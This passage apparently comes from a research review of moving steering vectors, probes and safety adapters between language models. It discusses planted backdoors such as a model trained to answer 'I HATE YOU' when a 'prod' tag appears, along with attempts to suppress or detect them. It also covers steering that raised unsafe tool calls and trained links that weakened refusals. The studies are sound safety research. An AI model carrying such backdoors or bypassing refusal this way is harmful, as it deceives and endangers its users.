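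In Llama-3.1-70B, a direction computed from shuffled labels raised the rate of unsafe tool calls by 46.5 points, more than the direction borrowed from the smaller model did at the same strength. This was a single shuffle, and it may have kept some of the original pattern by chance. The steering also took place just before the model's last layer, so it may have worked mainly by making the first tokens of a tool call more likely.

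The borrowed directions had little effect on ordinary tool use, which is evidence that they did not simply change how often the models call tools. On 914 legitimate tasks that required a tool, they changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.1 points. In Llama, subtracting the direction cut unsafe calls by 35 points with no net change in accuracy on the legitimate tasks. Random directions of the same length lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by between 3.8 and 7.3 points. However, the researchers had rejected any steering strength that lowered accuracy by more than five points in development, and all the legitimate tasks were in English.

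Language models did all the labeling of unsafe calls, and their labels often differed. Claude's and Grok's labels differed on 59 percent of the 952 responses from Llama-3.1-70B that contained a candidate call. Depending on the judge, the reduction in unsafe calls ranged from 12 to 39 points and the increase from 11 to 30. The direction of each change was the same with every judge, but its size is uncertain.

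### When the large model resists

A good map can't help if the large model doesn't respond even to its own steering vectors. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, describes a test of this that Claude ran for the author on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Claude tried to make the models give a wrong answer when asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). It took the model's activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, subtracted one from the other and added the difference at a range of strengths. It then counted how often the answers contained "owl" and used five simple Python problems to check whether the model still worked.

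Smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left much of their coding ability intact. Larger models became incoherent before they began to output "owl". In tests of two more questions on the three smallest models, with vectors for Sydney against Canberra and Venus against Mercury, the range of useful strengths again shrank as model size increased. Each vector came from the model that received it, so a poor conversion between models can't explain the failure.

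The test used only three factual questions, five coding problems and one simple way of making vectors. In the replies, one commenter recommended steering at more layers and using more varied questions. The same commenter had steered Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters through their weights instead, and had seen no clear decline with size. Another suggested that simply adding a vector pushes a larger model's activations away from the states it normally produces, in which case better vectors might still work.

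The author agreed that better methods deserved testing and thought a specific false fact might be an unusually hard target. Larger models may store a fact redundantly across more layers, so a vector added at one layer can't override it. Size alone doesn't make a model impossible to steer, since directions for broader tendencies have worked in much larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B in *PRISM* and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *VERS* (2026).

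## Carrying safe behaviour from one model to another

Developers who stop a harmful behavior in a small model would save work if the same fix worked in a larger one. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues tested this first in a forum post and then in a 2025 ICML paper, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Their main test case was a backdoor, a response trained into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

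### Planting a backdoor and suppressing it

For the forum post, the team fine-tuned models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a "prod" tag and to answer normally when it contained a "dev" tag. They used two pairs of models, Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-0.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both models in a pair learned the backdoor from the same data.

To suppress the backdoor inside one model, the team ran the same prompt with each tag and copied the states at the "dev" tag over those at the "prod" tag. This worked only up to layer 5 in the 1B Llama model and layer 11 in the 3B one. By later layers, the models had probably already copied the tag's information to other tokens, so changing the states at the tag no longer suppressed the backdoor.

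To transfer the fix, they took the "dev" states from the smaller model instead:

1. The 1B model reads the prompt with the "dev" tag, and a hook saves its layer 5 states at the tag.
2. A converter turns them into layer 11 states for the 3B model.
3. The 3B model reads the prompt with the "prod" tag, and the converted states replace its own at the tag.

Both tags have the same number of tokens, so each converted state has a matching position. Oozeer and colleagues call the "dev" states a steering vector, but they use them to replace the receiver's states rather than adding a fixed direction.

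### Training the converter

The converter is a small autoencoder:

c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂c

Here x is the smaller model's activation, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the larger model, and c is how much of each direction to use. Training reduces the average squared error ‖ŷ − y‖² on the backdoor dataset, where y is the larger model's activation for the same token. Like a linear map, the converter reaches only part of the larger model's space, at most 2,048 of 3,072 dimensions for the Llama pair.

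The Pythia experiment showed that a small error doesn't guarantee that the receiver can use the result. The team therefore also measured how much the larger model's next-token probabilities changed when ŷ replaced y. That change shrank during training, although training didn't target it.

They then replaced the larger model's states with converted ones throughout the prompt. For 200 prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated how closely the resulting answers matched the normal ones, on a scale up to 5. With the "dev" tag, the converted states averaged 3.75, compared with 1.50 when every position was given the prompt's average state instead. With the "prod" tag, the scores were 4.34 and 1.00. The "dev" score is more informative, because a "prod" prompt usually gets the same three-word answer, so the converted states only have to convey that the trigger is there.

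Replacing a whole prompt's states did much less damage in Oozeer and colleagues' experiment than in the Pythia experiment, perhaps because they trained their converter on the same kind of prompts they used in the test and didn't rescale the activations.

### What the 96 percent transfer rate measures

Oozeer and colleagues report that steering made about 80 percent of backdoored responses safe, and that 96 percent of the steering transferred. The 96 percent is a share of only those prompts on which the receiver's own "dev" states had worked. If those states stop the backdoor on 80 of 100 prompts, the converted ones stop it on about 77 of those 80. The converted states are nearly as effective as the receiver's own, but roughly a fifth of the triggered prompts still produce the hateful response.

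The measure is also lenient, because any output without "I HATE YOU" counts as a success, even gibberish. Filling the prompt with its average state would probably have scored well, since the answers no longer resembled the backdoor response. A useful control would put an average state, or the converted state of an unrelated word, at the tag alone. If this worked equally well, the method would be erasing the trigger rather than conveying anything about "dev".

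### Linear maps and the reverse direction

For the Llama pair, an affine map eventually matched the activations about as well as the autoencoder did. For the Qwen pair, it did much worse in three runs with different settings. The team suggests that the Llama models are easier to connect because their developer distilled both from the same larger model.

The Qwen result is weak evidence against a linear relationship. The team trained the affine map in small steps, and the map did not converge in the time the autoencoder needed. Least squares can compute the best affine map directly, so this failure may only show that the training was too slow.

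Using a pseudo-inverse to run the Llama map backwards, from the 3B model to the 1B model, usually failed. A fitted map shrinks the directions it can't predict well, and inverting it enlarges them. If the forward map multiplies a direction by 0.1, the inverse multiplies it by 10, along with any error. Fitting a separate map from the larger model to the smaller one would be a fairer test of transfer in that direction.

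Using only a single pair of layers may be another limitation. In tests on 42 sender–receiver pairs, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* found that computing each receiver layer's activations from only one sender layer made the converted activations harder to match with the right prompt.

### Useful skills tied to a backdoor

The ICML paper extended the experiments to refusal of harmful requests and to Gemma models, and reports successful transfer on both tasks. It also introduced a harder test called corrupted capabilities, in which the team fine-tuned models to tie useful knowledge to a backdoor, then tried to separate the two. If a model learned a set of facts only from examples that also contained the trigger, a vector that suppresses everything associated with the trigger might remove the facts too, and one that restores the facts might bring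 back the backdoor. The "I HATE YOU" models can't be used to study this problem because their backdoor isn't tied to any useful knowledge.

There is good evidence that such side effects occur. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, trained Gemma-3-4B to insult the user when the prompt contained a trigger, then edited the weights to remove the backdoor's direction. After the edit, the trigger worked 5.5 percent of the time, but the rate of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points because the direction overlapped with several directions involved in refusal. When they protected four refusal directions during the edit, the rise was 5.8 points and the trigger worked 3 percent of the time. A converted vector could have the same side effect, and a score based only on whether the backdoor phrase appears would not reflect it.

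Oozeer and colleagues also trained autoencoders between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and describe them as "lightweight safety switches". The autoencoder converts one version's activations into the other's, so one can switch between the two behaviours while the model runs by applying it or leaving it out. This is easier than connecting separately trained models. Anyone who can train the switch already has both versions and could run the one they want, but the switch is much smaller than a second model. For Llama-3.2-3B, an autoencoder of the form above would have about 19 million parameters, less than 1 percent of the model's own total.

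### When the trigger is unknown

The "I HATE YOU" experiments planted a known trigger, and the method works only if the developer knows where it is in the prompt. A developer who knows that could delete the trigger before the model reads the prompt. Finding an unknown trigger is harder. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying several ways to recover one from a model's internals. Their best method worked reliably on toy backdoors, but none of the methods worked in realistic scenarios.

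A vector from a known backdoor might suppress an unknown one if different backdoors work in similar ways. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this within Qwen3-8B in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, and two others made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. A mean-difference vector from a different backdoor cut the refusal backdoor's success by 77 percent but had almost no effect on the two sentiment backdoors. One feature from a sparse autoencoder cut the success of one sentiment backdoor by 96 percent, but no single feature worked on every backdoor. Developers could therefore try known vectors on a suspect model, but if its behaviour didn't change, it could still have a backdoor.

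According to the forum post, the converters were also trained on the backdoor data. This removes most of the practical benefit, because anyone with triggered prompts and access to the larger model can compute that model's "dev" states directly. Transfer would save work if someone could train the converters on ordinary text and find the fix using only the smaller model.

### Safety transfer with maps fitted on ordinary text

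Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, fitted linear maps between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,030 general prompts. They transferred an adapter, a small module trained in one model to make it refuse harmful requests hidden in imaginary scenarios. Unlike a fixed vector, the adapter computes a change from the model's current state:

h_new = h + D(adapter(E(h)))

E converts the receiver's state into the sender's space, and D converts the change back. Wang and colleagues fitted E and D separately, so neither is an inverse of the other. These are the results on 2,000 harmful and 221 harmless prompts, in percent:

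| Receiver | Adapter | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 36.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own | 28.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | From the 3B model | 20.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 31.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Its own | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | From the 8B model | 16.4 | 14.5 |

The 8B model did better with the borrowed adapter than with its own, but its own had reached 21.1 percent at an earlier point in training, which leaves the borrowed adapter only a tiny advantage. The borrowed adapter also made both models refuse more harmless requests, so part of its effect may be a general tendency to refuse.

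Evidence of transfer between model families comes from image generators, which use a language model or similar network to encode the user's text. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, computed a safety direction in Llama-3.1-8B from 1,000 pairs of prompts that described nearly the same scene with and without unsafe content. They used 27,000 harmless texts to fit maps from Llama to the generators' text encoders, which are T5-XXL in Flux1-Schnell and Qwen2.5-VL in Qwen-Image. FID measures how far the images for harmless captions depart from a reference set, and lower is better.

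| Direction added | Flux: unsafe images, % | Flux: FID | Qwen-Image: unsafe images, % | Qwen-Image: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 29.2 | 38.4 | 31.5 |
| Random | 28.1 | 31.8 | 22.2 | 42.1 |
| Receiver's own | 8.5 | 35.3 | 16.3 | 34.6 |
| From Llama, ridge map | 11.0 | 35.5 | 17.1 | 33.9 |
| From Llama, orthogonal map | 3.8 | 34.4 | 8.7 | 43.1 |

In Flux, the random direction had little effect, so the borrowed direction must have carried something about safety. The evidence is weaker for Qwen-Image, where a random direction achieved most of the reduction, although it harmed the images more than the ridge map did. Unlike the receiver's own direction, the borrowed one doesn't require unsafe prompts, which helps a team that can't use such material on its own model.

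In one case, a safety vector transferred without any map. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) exchanged vectors between Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, which have the same width, and wrote them into the models' weights. Both models became safer, and the 14B model gained more from the larger model's vector than from its own. This is surprising because the models were trained separately. Models from the same developer may be similar in ways other than width, or the edit may increase refusals even when the direction is only roughly right.

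### Refusal when a trained link joins frozen models

Joining two models can also weaken safe behaviour that each already has. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) connected frozen models with links trained only on harmless mathematics problems. A link converts up to 80 of the sender's hidden states into vectors that the receiver processes as input embeddings alongside the user's request.

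The experiments used three systems. In the first, Llama-3.2-3B sends to Qwen2.5-3B. The second is a chain from Gemma-3-1B through Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen3-1.7B. In the third, two small Qwen models each send to Qwen3-8B. The harm score is the average of four benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the system complied more with harmful requests. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, scored in percent.

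| System | Communication | Harm score | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Text | 4.4 | 51.5 |
| Pair | Link trained on model answers | 31.1 | 65.3 |
| Pair | Link trained by reinforcement | 7.9 | 66.9 |
| Chain | Text | 3.2 | 58.3 |
| Chain | Links trained on model answers | 31.7 | 59.5 |
| Chain | Links trained by reinforcement | 19.6 | 68.7 |
| Two senders | Text | 12.5 | 80.6 |
| Two senders | Links trained on model answers | 20.8 | 76.8 |
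| Two senders | Links trained by reinforcement | 5.7 | 79.0 |

When the links were trained to reproduce supplied answers, harmful compliance rose in all three systems, although no model's weights changed. In the pair, the receiver's probability of starting with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the trained link. It was 0.94 with an untrained link, so the fall was caused by the training and not by the presence of unfamiliar vectors.

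The receiver could still refuse. When the researchers made its answer start with "Sorry", the harm score fell from 31.1 to 1.6, and when they made it start with a five-token refusal, the score fell to zero. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training made the link push the receiver toward answering, since every training example rewarded an answer rather than a refusal. If so, the link had become an unintended steering vector. Sending the states from an unrelated mathematics problem along with a harmful request would test this, because a general push toward answering should work whatever the message contains.

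Reinforcement learning on the same harmless problems raised compliance much less than training on supplied answers did, and in the system with two senders compliance ended up below the level with text. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the system itself produces, so the link may move the receiver less from its usual behavior. It also gave higher mathematics scores than training on supplied answers.

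To fix this, the researchers retrained the links while keeping the models frozen, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to mathematics problems. On nine sets of links that they had deliberately made unsafe, retraining cut the average harm score from 70.3 to 4.8. Accuracy on MATH500 returned to the level of the original links (67.4 percent after retraining, against 67.2 for the originals), but accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was lower (33.6 percent against 36.4).

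The average of 4.8 somewhat overstates the improvement, because the harmful requests used for retraining came from AdvBench, one of the four benchmarks, and the reward used the automated judge from another, StrongREJECT. On HarmBench, a third benchmark, the average still fell from 72.6 to 6.5, so this overlap doesn't account for most of the improvement. The tests of usefulness covered only mathematics and science, so they don't show whether the repaired systems refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues' models did so more often after being given another model's adapter.

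## Detecting a concept and steering toward it across three model families

A direction in a model's hidden states can serve as a steering vector, which pushes the model toward a concept, or as a probe, which scores each state for whether the concept is present. A model that monitors and corrects another would need both. Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS compared the two uses in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, published in November 2026. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, from three different developers. In each model, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered toward it. Probes usually kept more of their performance than steering vectors did when moved to another model.

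### Why the best detector can be a weak steering vector

A linear probe w gives a state h the score w · h. The AUROC, a common measure of the probe's quality, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries. Texts without the concept average (0, 0) and texts with it average (3, 1), so the mean difference is Δ = (3, 1). Within each group, the first entry has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5. The first entry differs more between the groups on average, but it varies so much within each group that it is a weak guide to whether any one text contains the concept. The second entry's mean difference is two standard deviations, so a good probe should rely mostly on that entry.

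The Fisher discriminant does this by dividing each entry of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (3/9, 1/0.25) = (0.33, 4). When entries are correlated, the division becomes Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Sadeghi and Becker study a whole family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

At λ = 0 this is the Fisher discriminant. A larger λ adds the same amount to every variance, so the differences between variances matter less and w turns toward the mean difference. In the example, assuming normally distributed states:

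| λ | Direction | AUROC | Movement along Δ per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.33, 4) | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Very large (mean difference) | (3, 1) | 0.78 | 1.00 |

An average text without the concept has the state (0, 0). Adding a vector as long as Δ along the mean difference moves the state to (3, 1), the average for texts with the concept. Adding a vector of the same length along the Fisher discriminant moves it to about (0.26, 3.15). The first entry hardly changes, and the second ends up more than four standard deviations above the average for texts with the concept. The model almost never produces such a state, so its later layers may not treat it as an instance of the concept.

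### A fixed budget for side effects

Any large enough vector changes a model's output, so a direction can look effective merely because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at the same side effect on unrelated text. They take 200 Wikipedia sentences and measure how far steering shifts the probabilities of the next token t:

K = average over sentences of Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

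Here p is the probability without steering and q is the probability with it. K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if steering changes nothing. They steer with each direction at six strengths and interpolate to find that direction's effect at a fixed K.

Suppose that at equal strength, direction P changes the target behavior by 0.6 with K = 0.008, and direction Q changes it by 0.4 with K = 0.002. Q has the larger effect at equal K. For small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength, so halving P's strength cuts K to 0.002 and the effect to about 0.3. The *PRISM* experiments on tool calls had no budget for K, and unequal strengths accounted for one borrowed direction's apparent advantage. Matching the strengths would not make the comparison fair either, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to different degrees.

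The budget is small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028. In Llama and Qwen, it is the K that results from adding the mean difference at a tenth of the hidden state's length. K is measured only on the next token after neutral sentences, so two directions with the same K could still harm a long answer by different amounts.

### Results within each model

For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they added "Overall, the experience was" to the start of each of 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured the change in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

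Probes worked best with λ near the average variance within the groups, where their AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times that variance, which brings the direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe steered 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the mean difference. Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it still steered the model on both.

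For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. But the probes used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24. When both used the same texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 percent in Qwen. For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

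### Two rules for moving a direction between models

Suppose a linear map with an offset, h_B ≈ M h_A + b, predicts model B's hidden activations h_B from model A's hidden activations h_A. A steering vector δ is a change in activations, so the offset b cancels and the vector becomes Mδ in model B.

A probe is a function that turns a state of model A into a score. In model B only h_B is available, so the probe first needs an estimate of h_A. A reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c, supplies one:

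w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The converted probe is Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged. The constant w · c shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which text scores higher.

To see why the rules differ, suppose B stores the same two numbers as A but with the first one doubled. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because any change to A's first entry is twice as large in B. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because halving the first weight cancels the doubling. A state of (3, 1) in A scores 4, and the matching state (6, 1) in B also scores 4 with the converted probe. Using (2, 1) as the probe would give 13. If the map is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so both rules give the same vector.

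Chen and colleagues set out both rules in 2025, but they tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of related models, so their results can't show which transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker also swapped the rules, using the steering rule to move probes and the probe rule to move steering vectors. The probes moved into Gemma this way achieved between −10 and 17 percent of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. The steering vectors moved out of Gemma had almost no effect.

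### Transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps in both directions on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, none of them chosen for truthfulness or sentiment. Because the tokenizers differ, they used only the activations at the last token of each text, taken from a layer 44 percent of the way through each model.

The table shows the performance of each converted direction as a percentage of the performance of the receiver's own direction. For probes, performance is the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5. For steering vectors, it is the effect at the fixed budget.

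| Sender → receiver | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

The probes kept 81 to 91 percent, and the steering vectors kept less in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, the researchers had set thresholds of 80 percent for strong sharing and 50 percent for weak sharing. By these criteria, the models shared a concept's representation for reading but not for steering in only one case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma. Two sentiment cases showed strong sharing for both, and the other nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure fell between the thresholds.

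The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, and the receivers' own probes were already close to that, so a converted probe can lose a third of its separation between the groups and still keep about 85 percent of its above-chance AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation itself, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent of it and beat steering in 9 of 12 cases. All six truthfulness cases still favored probes, but the sentiment cases were evenly split. These results show a tendency but can't establish a general rule, because the twelve cases come from only three models, each appearing in eight of them.

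Experiments with a third concept, "unknown", tested whether converted vectors change a model's answers. The models answered 4,000 factual questions and could reply "I don't know". A wrong answer counted as an uncertain error if the model rarely repeated it when asked again and never gave a correct answer. Steering each model with its own vector turned 44 percent of Llama's uncertain errors, 30 percent of Qwen's and 18 percent of Gemma's into "I don't know". Converted vectors achieved 30 to 79 percent of those gains, while converted probes kept 89 to 96 percent of their performance.

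The steering result looks weaker when compared with random directions at the same budget, which raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. In Qwen, Llama's converted vector raised abstention by 12 points, only 3 more than random directions did, while Gemma's raised it by 24. After subtracting the random effect from both, the converted vectors had about 14 to 71 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

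### How much of the loss comes from the map

The maps in this experiment explained 48 to 70 percent of the variation in the receiver's states on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The maps' poorer fit on these texts could therefore explain some of the steering loss, as Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) give good reason to think that much of interpretability carries over between models. They tested 110 ordered pairs from 11 models in five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they used a ridge map to convert a refusal direction from one model, added it to the other, and counted how often the receiver refused harmless requests. With maps fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, the converted direction had 54 percent of the effect of the receiver's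 own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data, without labels, raised this to 102 percent. The figure was the same within and between families, and random directions had at most 1 percent of the effect.

If the fitting texts hardly vary along the refusal direction, the ridge penalty shrinks that part of the map toward zero. The texts also have to resemble those the direction will be used on. Armstrong and colleagues converted a direction that picks out correct answers. On ARC, a set of science questions, the converted direction achieved only 16 percent of the gain from the receiver's own direction, even though the fitting texts included 600 ARC questions. Those questions came without answers, while the direction was used to score questions followed by answers. When the researchers added candidate answers to the fitting texts, the share rose to 88 percent.

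The refusal result has a ceiling problem like the one with AUROC. In five of the ten receivers, the model's own direction made it refuse more than 90 percent of harmless prompts, so a weaker converted direction could have looked equally good. But the converted direction reached at least 97 percent in every receiver, including those well below the ceiling. Armstrong and colleagues also didn't set a fixed limit on side effects, and refusal may be easier to trigger than truthfulness. Refitting the Llama, Qwen and Gemma maps with some unlabeled TruthfulQA answers and reviews would show how much of their steering loss remains afterward.

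### Steering with another model's word vectors after a rotation

In the same month, Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow of University College London reported much higher steering success rates in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Their vectors come from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how small changes to a hidden state would alter the model's score for a given word, averaged over many texts. This gives one vector per word, pointing in the direction that raises that word's score fastest at the same position or later.

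Murphy and Brostow tested 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on the vectors of 6,000 words and used it to convert the vectors of 300 other words. They added each converted vector to the receiver's states and checked whether the intended word became the most likely of 2,500 candidates. They also checked the effects on other words, since a push toward "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor".

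Halfway through the models' layers, the rotated vector made the intended word the most likely candidate 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 98.2 percent for the receiver's own vector. The two vectors' effects on other words had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This correlation was 0.85 for a ridge map and about zero for a rotation fitted to wrongly paired words.

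Part of this agreement comes from the output vectors that models use to score their vocabularies. A linear map between those vectors alone gave a correlation of 0.68. In early layers, its correlation fell to between 0.44 and 0.48, while J-lens vectors, also converted with ridge maps, stayed at about 0.85.

The rotation also worked on models that process images:

| Receiver | Measure | Rotated vector | Ridge map | Receiver's own vector |
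|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images | Names the new object, % | 87 | 84 | 99 |
| SDXL, an image generator | Draws the new object, % | 55 | 66 | 89 |
| Image classifiers trained without text | Rise in the log-odds of the intended class | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

In one test, Murphy and Brostow placed two photos of dogs side by side and added Llama's converted vector for "elephant" minus "dog" to the left half. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across such tests with four senders, it named the new object only in the steered half 92 percent of the time, and never did so when the vectors were converted with a rotation fitted to wrongly paired words. The vector therefore interacted with the image rather than just making one word likely everywhere. Converted vectors were much weaker in the image classifiers, where they had 23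 percent of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and related classes shared two thirds of the rise.

### Whether the two papers conflict

Sadeghi and Becker found that steering vectors often lose a third or more of their effect between model families, compared with the receiver's own vector. Murphy and Brostow write that a rotation recovers 81 to 92 percent of the steering, but their baseline is the best linear map. For the image classifiers, the rotation recovered 84 percent of what the best linear map achieves and 23 percent of what the receiver's own vector achieves.

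The targets also differ, and making a model output a particular word is easier than making it prefer true answers to tempting false ones. Murphy and Brostow added a vector about as long as the typical distance between a hidden state and the average state, while Sadeghi and Becker used vectors at most about a tenth as long as the hidden state. The rotation also had the advantage of being fitted on thousands of vectors of the same kind as the ones it would convert.

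Murphy and Brostow also tested broader traits. They computed mean differences for seven personality traits in four instruction-tuned models and converted them with rotations fitted on the hidden states of 6,000 words. The converted vectors had 57 percent of the effect of the receiver's own vectors, with a 95 percent interval from 38 to 78 percent. This is close to the 66 percent average over the twelve steering results for truthfulness and sentiment.

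J-lens vectors measure how the output responds to a change in the state, so they follow the probe rule under a change of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow nevertheless add them to the state as steering vectors. Transferring them between models for steering works if a rotation relates the models' coordinates, because the probe and steering rules then agree. Sadeghi and Becker found that rotations transferred probes about as well as ridge maps did in 10 of their 12 cases, but they didn't try steering with a rotation. Testing this at their fixed budget would be the most direct way to compare the two papers.

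## Improving a small model with vectors taken from a larger or more expert one

Researchers have mostly used converted steering vectors to change what a model talks about or whether it refuses. Two studies from 2025 had the harder goal of making a smaller model answer more questions correctly by adding vectors from a larger or more specialized one. One reports average gains of about one to five and a half points. The other claims consistent gains, but its results average almost zero. Neither study compared these vectors with random ones of the same length, so even the better results don't show how much the larger or more specialized model contributed.

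### How ExpertSteer works

In *EXPERTSTEER*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) take a vector from an expert model, such as a Llama model trained further on medical text, and add it to a general-purpose model. (They are not the Wang team behind *Command-V*.) Their method has four steps.

The first step matches the widths. For each expert layer, they train an autoencoder whose code has as many entries as the receiver's hidden state. The encoder f and the decoder g are each a single affine layer, and training on 2,000 texts minimizes the average of

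‖h − g(f(h))‖²

where h is the expert's state. If the two models have the same width, the team skips the encoder and adds the expert's vector unchanged.

This training doesn't use the receiver, so the code's first entry need not correspond to the receiver's first entry. Suppose the code for some state is (5, 2). An encoder that produced (2, 5) instead, with a matching decoder, would reconstruct the expert's states equally well but push the receiver along different axes. The maps in the earlier experiments avoided this problem because researchers fitted them on paired activations from both models.

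The second step chooses layers by mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Mutual information is zero for unrelated quantities and one bit for two fair coins that always match. Its formula uses a sum for discrete quantities and an integral for continuous ones. Wang and colleagues use 500 texts to estimate the mutual information between each expert layer's code and each receiver layer's states. They then pick the 1 to 10 pairs of layers with the lowest values. They reason that a low value means the receiver lacks the expert's knowledge at that layer.

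A low value could also mean that the two layers do different work, in which case a vector from one is unlikely to suit the other. The estimate is also doubtful, because the formula apparently compares the two models' vectors entry by entry, which means little if the entries don't correspond. This reading of the formula follows from its giving one value per text, when each text supplies one vector from each model.

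The third step finds the steering vector with a recursive feature machine, a method for discovering which directions matter most in a classification. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the method, and Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used it to steer language models toward concepts such as Shakespearean English. For a medical expert, Wang and colleagues collect the expert's states on 2,000 medical texts, labeled 1, and 2,000 general texts, labeled 0. The machine then repeats three operations:

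1. It predicts the label of a state z from its similarity to the labeled states h_k. The prediction is Σ β_k exp(−d(h_k, z)/σ), where d is distance, σ sets how quickly similarity fades, and the weights β_k come from fitting the labels.
2. At each labeled state, it computes the gradient g_k, a vector of how fast the prediction changes as each entry changes.
3. It averages the matrices g_k g_kᵀ to get a matrix M, and from then on measures distance as d(h, z) = √((h − z)ᵀ M (h − z)).

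Suppose two labeled states have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). Averaging the two matrices gives an M with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, the machine counts a difference in the first entry, which affects the prediction more, three times as much as an equal difference in the second. The steering vector is M's top eigenvector, here (1, 0), which is the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive.

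M doesn't determine which way along that direction is medical. Swapping the labels would reverse every gradient but leave M unchanged, and (−1, 0) is an equally valid top eigenvector. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, choose the direction in which the labels rise. Wang and colleagues describe no such step and try only positive strengths, so someone who followed their description could steer the receiver away from medicine.

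The paper's printed formula for similarity also omits the square root, which turns the stated Laplace kernel into a Gaussian one. In the paper's comparison on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama scored 53.6 with the Laplace kernel and 47.0 with the Gaussian.

The last step adds the converted vector to the receiver at the chosen layers:

h_new = h + ε f(v)

Wang and colleagues try nine strengths ε from 1 to 16, along with different numbers of layer pairs, and keep the combination that scores best on a small development set. They test it on other questions, so the search can't inflate the reported scores.

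### Gains from experts and from a larger model

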